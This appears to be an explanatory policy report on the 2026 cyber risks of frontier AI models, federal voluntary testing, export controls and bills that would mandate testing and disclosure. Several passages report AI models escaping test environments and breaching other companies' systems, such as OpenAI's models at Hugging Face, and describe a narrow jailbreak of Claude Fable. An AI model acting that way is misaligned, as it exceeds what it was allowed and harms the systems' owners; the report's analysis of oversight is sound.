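# Whether the cyber risks of frontier AI justify mandatory federal testing and disclosure, and how banks and critical infrastructure can prepare

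## What the dispute is about

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 the best of them became so good at finding software flaws and using them to break into systems that US officials began to treat them as a danger to the financial system. Federal agencies test some of these models before public release, but only if the developer agrees. Congress is weighing bills that would make testing mandatory and require developers to report results and incidents to the government. The dispute is over whether the cyber risk justifies such a mandate. There is also a practical question that cannot wait for Congress, which is how banks, utilities, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure (systems whose failure would seriously harm national security, the economy or public health) can prepare before a more capable model comes out.

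### The events of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it would not release it publicly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the model's tests and risks, gives the main reason as the model's ability to hack without human help, by finding and exploiting flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the makers did not know about. Anthropic instead gave access, for defensive work only, to selected organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Even Anthropic's own policy on dangerous capabilities, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model.

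The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bloomberg, which broke the story, dates the meeting to Tuesday 7 April in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026) gives the same date, based on Reuters' own sources. Claims Journal's version, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), is dated 13 April but still places the meeting "this week", so a reader could easily date it a week late.

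Bloomberg named five banks whose chief executives the officials had summoned: Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo. CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met* confirmed from its own sources that Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase was also invited but could not attend. The best-supported count is therefore five present and a sixth invited, but other banks may have attended because Bloomberg introduced its list with the word "include".

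Bessent later said that he and Powell had told the banks to take the model seriously and use it to find holes in their defences, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Part of the worry was about the Federal Reserve's payment systems, which banks use to pay one another. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reported that financial institutions had warned the Treasury about these systems. One of them, Fedwire, carried more than 54 million transfers worth over $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, and the private alternatives lack the capacity to replace it. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* notes that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, so the banks had to work out for themselves what the warning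 obliged them to do.

Anthropic soon released a model of this class for general use. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June with safeguards against hacking (measures that make a model refuse, block or redirect harmful requests), Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Mueller reported that within weeks the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that took both Mythos and Fable offline for a time. The government therefore had some compulsory power over these models, even while its testing of them stayed voluntary.

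### How a flaw becomes a break-in

In a hypothetical case, a small software company sells banks a program for receiving scanned documents from customers. The program reserves memory for a file name of 200 characters but never checks whether a name is longer. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system's owner did not permit. It may remain in the code for twenty years without causing harm. Then someone discovers that an overlong name with the right content spills into the part of memory that controls what the program does next, so the bank's server carries out commands hidden in the name. This working method is called an exploit, and anyone who has it can take control of the server by uploading one file.

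Fixing a flaw takes more steps than exploiting it. The software company has to learn of the flaw, write a patch (here, a line or two that rejects long names), make sure it breaks nothing else, and publish it. Then every bank has to install it. A large bank might do so in two days, but a small one that can restart the server only during a monthly maintenance window might need four weeks, and it remains vulnerable until then.

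It may even do harm, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of the program, see the added check and work backwards. This used to be slow work for scarce specialists. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 25 N-days (flaws that are already public but that many users have yet to patch) from 2020. Attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft had published the relevant fix, when many machines still lacked it.

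When Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave Mythos Preview recent patches for the Firefox browser, the model built its first working exploit in just under an hour. Windows' automatic update service typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices. The tests covered only one stage of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against one component, not the whole browser, and a real intruder must also choose a target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But the time it took to write an exploit had given defenders most of their time to patch.

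### Why the order of access matters

Attackers and defenders do mostly the same technical work, and only what they do after finding a flaw tells them apart. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers search for flaws. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and ask the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to check the guess, and writes a report with a demonstration that the flaw is real. The demonstration helps a defender separate true findings from false alarms, but it also gives an attacker the beginning of an exploit.

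Anthropic could not simply have built the model to patch vulnerabilities without also making it better at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues say the company did not train the model specifically for these skills, which came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They say the same gains improved both its patching and its exploits.

Defenders need more time than attackers after a model finds a flaw. In the upload program example, suppose a model finds the flaw in one night, the software company takes a week to publish a patch, and the small bank takes four weeks to install it. If the company has the model six weeks before any intruder does, the bank installs the patch about a week before an intruder gets the model. If the company and an intruder get the model on the same day, the intruder has an exploit by morning and about five weeks to use it. People in this debate use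 "head start" to mean the interval between defenders' access to a model, or to its findings, and attackers' access to an equally capable one. A head start helps only if defenders use it, and only for the software they examine. Carlini and colleagues wrote that, in April, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found still had no patch.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the end. They cite the precedent of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. When fuzzers were first used on a large scale, people feared they would help attackers. They did, but they have since become a standard defensive tool. In the short term, Carlini and colleagues think attackers could gain the advantage if developers release models carelessly. The forecast comes from a company with a product to sell and rests on a single precedent,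 but the weaker claim, that the transition is the dangerous period, follows from patching rates alone.

### Testing, disclosure and approval

People in the debate often conflate three measures. One is pre-release testing, which means measuring what a model can do before customers or the public can use it. Testers might, for example, tell the model to break into practice systems and record how far it gets. If the law required only testing, the developer could still release the model the next day, whatever the results. A pre-release test can also take place after the developer's own staff have begun using the model. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for wide internal use from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

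Disclosure to government means a developer tells federal agencies about a model's capabilities, its test results, or incidents such as the model's theft or use in an attack. The agencies do not have to run their own tests. The duty can also last as long as the model is in use, which is important because many problems occur after release.

An approval requirement forbids release until an authority consents. The authority needs the information that testing and disclosure supply, but it can also refuse release. The power to refuse requires a standard for refusing, a deadline and presumably some means of appeal, which a duty to test or disclose does not have to include. To an outsider, a review period before release can look much like a permit. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, asks developers to allow 30 days for review of certain models before release, but Mitchell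 (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the order imposes no licensing, pre-clearance or permitting.

The events of April fit these headings fairly well. Anthropic had let outside groups, including government organisations, test Mythos Preview, and it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Testing and disclosure had therefore both happened without a mandate. The role of approval is less clear. Anthropic presents the decision to withhold the model as its own, but Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, told Fox News that the company had agreed to hold back until officials "have figured everything out", as quoted by Bloomberg. If both accounts are right, officials had an informal say over the release, even though no rule required their approval.

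Security specialists also use "disclosure" to mean reporting a software flaw to the software's maker. When Mythos Preview finds a flaw in someone's program, Anthropic has human experts check the most severe findings, reports them privately to the program's maintainers, and publishes the details no later than 135 days afterwards. These reports are meant to get another organisation's product patched, whereas disclosure to government concerns the model itself. A developer could do either without the other, for example by sending Washington every test score it has while the flaws its model found remain unpatched.

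### Who the actors are

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI build the models and decide when to release them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with all five, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, PYMNTS reported. The executive order assigns the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and gathers electronic intelligence, to decide which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models, using a classified benchmark described in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps civilian agencies and private operators protect their systems. The Treasury looks after the financial system as a whole and, under the order, runs a new clearinghouse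 for software flaws.

Bank supervisors, mainly the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, examine individual banks and can make them hold capital against losses from cyberattacks. Operators are the banks, utilities, hospitals and others that run the software. They have little influence over AI models, but a patch usually protects nobody until they install it.

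### What "justify" requires

The argument that the cyber risks of frontier models justify a mandate depends on four claims, and it fails if any of them is false.

The risk has to be serious, meaning that models must add substantially to the harm attackers can do, not just perform well in tests. Experts disagreed about this from the start. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* quotes the security expert Alex Stamos, who dismissed Anthropic's framing as a "marketing schtick", and the investor Ramez Naam, who saw a "relatively normal" release. The tone of official statements is a poor guide to the risk, because a Treasury Secretary has good reason to keep depositors calm whatever the facts are. Penley's (2026) *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks* reported that by May Bessent was describing the April meeting as "less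 dramatic" than it had seemed, while still speaking of a "step change" in one model's power. In November, after technology outages at some of the biggest banks, he said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that Americans need not worry about their financial institutions.

The measure has to reduce the risk. Testing a model does not fix the hole in the upload program, so it helps only if someone acts on the result, for example by delaying the release, strengthening the safeguards or warning the banks. The measure must also cover the models that attackers would use, which may include foreign and open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, and the developer cannot withdraw them.

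A mandate also has to achieve more than voluntary practice already does. In April 2026, Anthropic tested its model, briefed officials and withheld the model though no law required it to, which suggests that a mandate would have added little in that case. But one company's restraint is weak evidence of how its competitors would act, or how the same company would act under more competitive pressure. Anthropic warned, in a passage that CBS News quoted, that such capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely".

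Finally, the benefits of a federal requirement have to outweigh its drawbacks. It takes money and staff time, and it delays the release of models. The delay can keep a model from defenders as well as attackers, unless defenders get early access. Test results are also sensitive, since a leak could show attackers what to try. Bessent, who wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, spoke in May of an "important calculus here between innovation and safety". Because an approval requirement is more burdensome than a testing mandate, a person can consistently think that only the testing mandate is justified.

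There are three main positions. Supporters of mandatory testing and disclosure hold that the danger is too great to leave to each developer's goodwill, and that the government should have a legal right to know what a model can do before its release. Advocates of voluntary cooperation agree that the government should test models, but think it can get the access it needs by agreement, without the delay and rigidity of a legal duty. A third group would put the effort into defences rather than into regulating models, because it expects capable models to reach attackers whatever American law requires. This group also questions whether testing a model makes any bank or water plant harder to break into.

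## Federal testing of frontier models as it stands

As of December 2026, the federal government can ask a developer to let it test a frontier model, but no federal law requires the developer to agree. The government did use compulsion in June, but it relied on export controls and acted after the model's public release.

### CAISI's agreements

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency in the Commerce Department. NIST's early agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for publishing anything about the tests, and they did not cover other frontier developers. Three other frontier developers have since signed agreements, but Meta had not as of May.

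In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule, under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, that would have required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results. The department never finalised the rule, and President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

Executive Order 14409 puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of a new set of tests instead of building on CAISI's work. The three agencies need only consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence from the order. The government now has two voluntary testing channels, and the order does not specify how they relate to each other.

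### What section 3 of the order asks for

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. An earlier version set the review period at 90 days, and the final order cut it to 30. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change the AI industry's "latest victory" over heavier federal oversight.

The testing provisions are in section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at hacking. They also had to choose a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not otherwise define the term, so a reader without a security clearance cannot tell which models it covers.

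The director of the NSA makes the decision. The director must consult several other officials, including the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House) and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. Read literally, the order lets the NSA director choose only the threshold and leaves the judgement on each model to "the Federal Government". The difference may not matter much in practice, because a model's score largely determines whether it is above the threshold.

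A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered, but section 3 gives officials no way to make it ask. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. The developer and the government can also work together to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, mainly to secure critical infrastructure.

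The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, not before public release. News reports often get this wrong. *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes a review of up to a month before "public release", and SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) describes it similarly.

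The mistake changes who sees the model first. Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and software companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. Under the order, the government would get access as early as 30 January, up to a month before any partner. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, the government would get the model on 1 April, a month after the banks. The order sets no minimum time between partner access and public release, so the developer could release the model publicly on 2 March and still follow section 3. The order also doesn't cover a developer that has no partners and releases straight to the public.

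The closing clause of section 3 rules out any reading that would authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) takes this as support for the administration's stated preference for a voluntary approach. But the clause limits only what agencies may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves all the powers they already have under other laws, including export control.

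The Congressional Research Service points out that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the threshold covers too few models, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Participating developers may have to answer probing questions about a model's design, its training data and their own test results. The order provides no new money and relies on what Congress has already appropriated.

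### The framework of August

A White House official said the agencies finished the voluntary framework by the deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A day earlier, SiliconANGLE had described it as a draft that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were about to review at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. Both accounts may be right, since the agencies could have met their deadline with a version on which they still wanted comments, and the official did mention talks on next steps.

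The White House had published nothing by then about how developers would submit their models, how the agencies would test them, or what officials might recommend after a worrying result. The order called for a classified benchmark but did not require all of these procedures to be secret. If a developer releases a model with no mention of a federal review, the secrecy prevents banks and other operators from knowing whether the model fell below the threshold, went through the review, or never entered it.

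Officials reportedly told AI companies in early August that the framework's review would not apply to American open-weight models. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include those with frontier-level capabilities, according to a WIRED report described in PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). The original exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and users can remove its safeguards, so the check before release is the last one the developer can act on. Even with the reported change, the framework would cover only developers that volunteer.

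### The export controls of June

The government took its most forceful action before the framework existed. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected customers. Fable 5, a limited and less capable version, had been public for three days. The ban applied both inside the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

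Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this was necessary to ensure compliance. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so selling only to American addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, and it said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they now need ways to check their users' nationality.

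The administration's reasons are not entirely clear. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. In the summary of *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), an unnamed senior official said that the company's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. SiliconANGLE gave another reason, the fear that foreign adversaries might use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure. The two explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for testing, which can measure how dangerous a model is but would have done little to restore officials' trust in the company.

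Anthropic believed that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

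Anthropic's main argument rests on the difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to give some forbidden help in particular circumstances, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent them all. A universal jailbreak would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic said that nobody had found one in Fable, although the company's staff, outside firms and the US and British governments had together spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

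Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the technique it described shows why cyber safeguards are hard to design. Attackers can make the same requests as defenders, and a model that refused them all would be of little use for defence.

On 14 June more than 100 security experts and executives, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, asked the government to lift the controls. In their letter, reported by ABC News, they said that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them regularly used other models for security work. They also thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from American defenders when Chinese models were only months behind. These two arguments conflict somewhat, because if other models are nearly as good, neither attackers nor defenders lose much from the controls.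 The signatories also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks, a request that does not depend on either argument.

The export controls lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had worked with regulators to strengthen its safety systems. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that the company added a classifier, an automatic filter, to block exploit attempts and then restored access gradually.

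Testing before release did not protect Anthropic from a US government directive, issued three days after Fable's launch, that took the model off the market. By the company's account, the government had helped test the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

### Whether current practice amounts to approval

Three Ropes & Gray lawyers argued in Law360 that whether the voluntary system stays voluntary depends largely on details the order left open, such as the benchmark's criteria and the framework's terms. Those details could turn a collaboration into "de facto compliance expectations", according to Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine Trump Administration AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) cites an analysis by Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled "AI Governance by Phone Call".

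OpenAI's experience is one piece of evidence for this view. SiliconANGLE reported in August that the White House had recently told the company to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. But the report covers this in a single sentence, with no legal basis for the instruction and no mention of what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. It is much weaker evidence than the directive to Anthropic, and it does not suggest that the government placed export controls on OpenAI's models.

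Developers do not need federal approval to release a model, and Anthropic released Fable 5 without a permit a week after the order. But developers now know that the government can force a model off the market at a few hours' notice, so a cautious company will want some assurance from officials before a big release. This gives the government some of the influence of an approval requirement without the procedural limits that a developer could expect under a law.

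Anthropic objected to this more than to the power itself. Its statement on the shutdown supports a government power to block unsafe releases if it rests on a statute and a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The voluntary framework is also at risk, because a developer that expects officials to use what they learn against it has less reason to show them an unfinished model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic affects companies' compliance and future policy.

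### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, and concern spread from what people might do with models to what models might do without instructions. On 29 September the White House responded with an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

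Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement, called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into systems. They also agreed to outside evaluation and to reviews by an independent committee of the board. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. Meta and Nvidia did, although they were not among the five companies that had CAISI agreements in May.

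The White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and continued to oppose federal legislation, Duball reported. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described them as a start and not the only step the companies would take.

The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees the next steps. On 15 October it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, among other risks, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

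The task force comes closest to a federal system of disclosure. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting. A developer that reports late therefore risks officials' displeasure, which is a real threat after June, but does not break a reporting law.

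The September agreement had no dates, but the task force and the six companies set some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date without a completed audit. The commitments remain voluntary and concern how companies supervise themselves, and they do not give federal agencies a right to test a model before release.

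### Binding rules in the states and in Europe

California has binding rules for frontier developers. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and an imminent danger to life within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers, but it does not test models or approve their release. Duball reported that plaintiffs cite the law in a class action over the breach of Hugging Face, an AI company, by OpenAI's models.

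New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws. It ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" ones and refer them to a Justice Department task force set up to challenge them in court, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

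The European Union goes further than either state. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American company that offers such a model in the EU must therefore already test it by law, but the Act gives US agencies no right to see the results.

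## The case for mandatory testing and disclosure

Supporters of a mandate want federal agencies to have a legal right to examine frontier models and act on what they find, as the European Commission already has. Supporters include members of Congress from both parties, campaign groups, the state attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September 2026, and OpenAI, which called for mandatory rules the same month. Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Supporters agree that voluntary commitments are not enough, but their bills would impose quite different requirements.

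### Why supporters want a law

Most of the people whom an attacker could harm with a frontier model had no say in its release. If an intruder uses one to break into the small bank with the flawed upload program, the bank and its customers bear the losses. The developer earns money from the release and bears little of the cost of the attack, so it has less reason than the public to delay it. "No industry gets to police itself," Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). She complains that developers set their own rules even as their models escape from tests and "hack other companies' systems", as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July.

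This argument supports some remedy, but not necessarily testing. Congress could instead make developers pay for the damage their models cause. But liability works poorly if nobody can tell which model an intruder used or if the damage exceeds what the developer can pay, and it helps a bank only after a break-in.

The argument for disclosure is that only the developer knows what its model can do before release. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, and in that time a bank could have learned of its abilities only if Anthropic or an official chose to tell it. In a letter to the Senate of 16 September, a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies complained that lawmakers and the public lack "meaningful insight" into the models' abilities. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter.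 Republicans make the same point. Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah said that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana said in a statement on Congresswoman Trahan's website that a model's escape from its developer's testing environment was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

However, disclosure to the government makes a bank safer only if officials pass on a warning the bank can use. Most of the bills contain little about sharing such warnings.

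Competition discourages developers from delaying a release to let others prepare. Suppose two developers finish equally capable models on the same day. One spends two months letting software companies patch their products, while the other releases at once and wins the customers. The careful developer has lost business and protected hardly anyone, because attackers can use its rival's model. A rule that binds both would remove this disadvantage. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, makes a similar argument in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He supports the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but says legislation is needed to make them "a requirement of all companies". The argument is weaker for models from developers that American law cannot reach.

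Supporters also point out that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise or never make one. The coalition says such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Microsoft, for example, did not sign the Joint Commitment in September.

The voluntary system does not bind the government either. In August, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia and four other Democrats wrote to the administration about what the Office of Senator Warner (2026) called its "haphazard" responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asks which legal powers officials intend to use to restrict models and which agencies make the decisions. After the June export controls, a developer may well prefer a statute, even a demanding one. Large developers now ask for rules probably partly for this reason and partly because the rules would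 also bind their competitors.

### Senator Warner's bill

Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is the bill that deals most directly with cyber risk to infrastructure. It would require developers to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The access would include the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the software needed to run it.

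The bill defines a frontier model by its abilities, not by its size or cost. It covers any model that performs at a high level, or that someone could modify to do so, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST would develop the evaluations used to decide which capabilities count. Its members would come from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA and the Treasury, along with outside experts, including some from AI companies. The Commerce Secretary would have 90 days to set up the board, but the bill gives no separate start date for the duty to provide access, so developers would apparently have to judge at first whether the law applied to their models.

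For banks and utilities, the most useful provision is a test-bed, a secure environment at the NSA where they could try an unreleased model against systems like their own. Companies that build or maintain software for critical infrastructure could use it too. In the upload-program example, the software company could find the missing check before any of the AI developer's customers had the model. The bill would subsidise the test-bed but sets no minimum time for operators to use it, and 21 days is short for a bank that needs four weeks to install a patch.

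NIST would also run a registry of publicly available frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before release but could contest the requirement. They could also attest that they had submitted the model to the test-bed.

A developer that failed to give the NSA access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available, or at least $36.5 million over a year. The bill sets no maximum. Before enforcing the rule, the Attorney General would have to notify the developer and give it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer could skip the review, sell the model until the notice arrived and, it seems, pay nothing if it then complied. This is a serious weakness when a model can write an exploit in under an hour. Developers of open-weight models could not comply after release, because they cannot withdraw a model once its weights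 are public.

More oddly, the penalty clause might make the size of a developer's fine depend on when the NSA sends it security guidance. The clause counts the days on which the model was available "without having obtained the voluntary security guidance" that the NSA is to share after testing, and the NSA has no deadline for sending it. Developers would not have to follow this guidance, which the bill elsewhere describes as a way to inform voluntary action by vendors. The clause may be left over from an earlier draft in which the developer's duty was to obtain the guidance. Read literally, it would give the NSA some power to prolong the fines of a developer that had missed the 21-day deadline, but no such power over a developer that had met it.

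The bill would also give the NSA less power than its access to models may suggest. The NSA could not block a release, whatever its tests found, and the bill does not expressly require it to test every model it receives. Reporting security and safety incidents to NIST would remain voluntary. The bill directs the NSA to draw on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force.

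### The FRONTIER Act

The main House bill would instead have private auditors check how developers manage their risks. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

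The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer's duties grow with its size. The "large" tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and the "very large" tier at $5 billion and $10 billion. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, whereas Warner's definition would still cover them.

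All covered developers would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents to Commerce. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. Very large developers would have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that could see unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is closer to an audit of the company than to a test of how well its model can hack, though the verifier would have to propose benchmarks for its work.

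The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack that shut down a hospital chain at a cost of $300 million would not qualify unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. Nor would a long series of thefts from small banks, if each counted as a separate incident. The duty to report is broader. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds of reportable incident, including the theft of a model's weights, require no harm. It puts the reporting deadline at 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier bill. It also notes that the government could act only on large events, though it would learn about many others.

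According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

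These rules would have changed the dispute in June, when Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The July bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly, a few minor, already known vulnerabilities would hardly have met the billion-dollar threshold. The administration could still have argued that its export controls had another purpose, such as keeping the technology from foreign adversaries, and the bill might not have stopped it.

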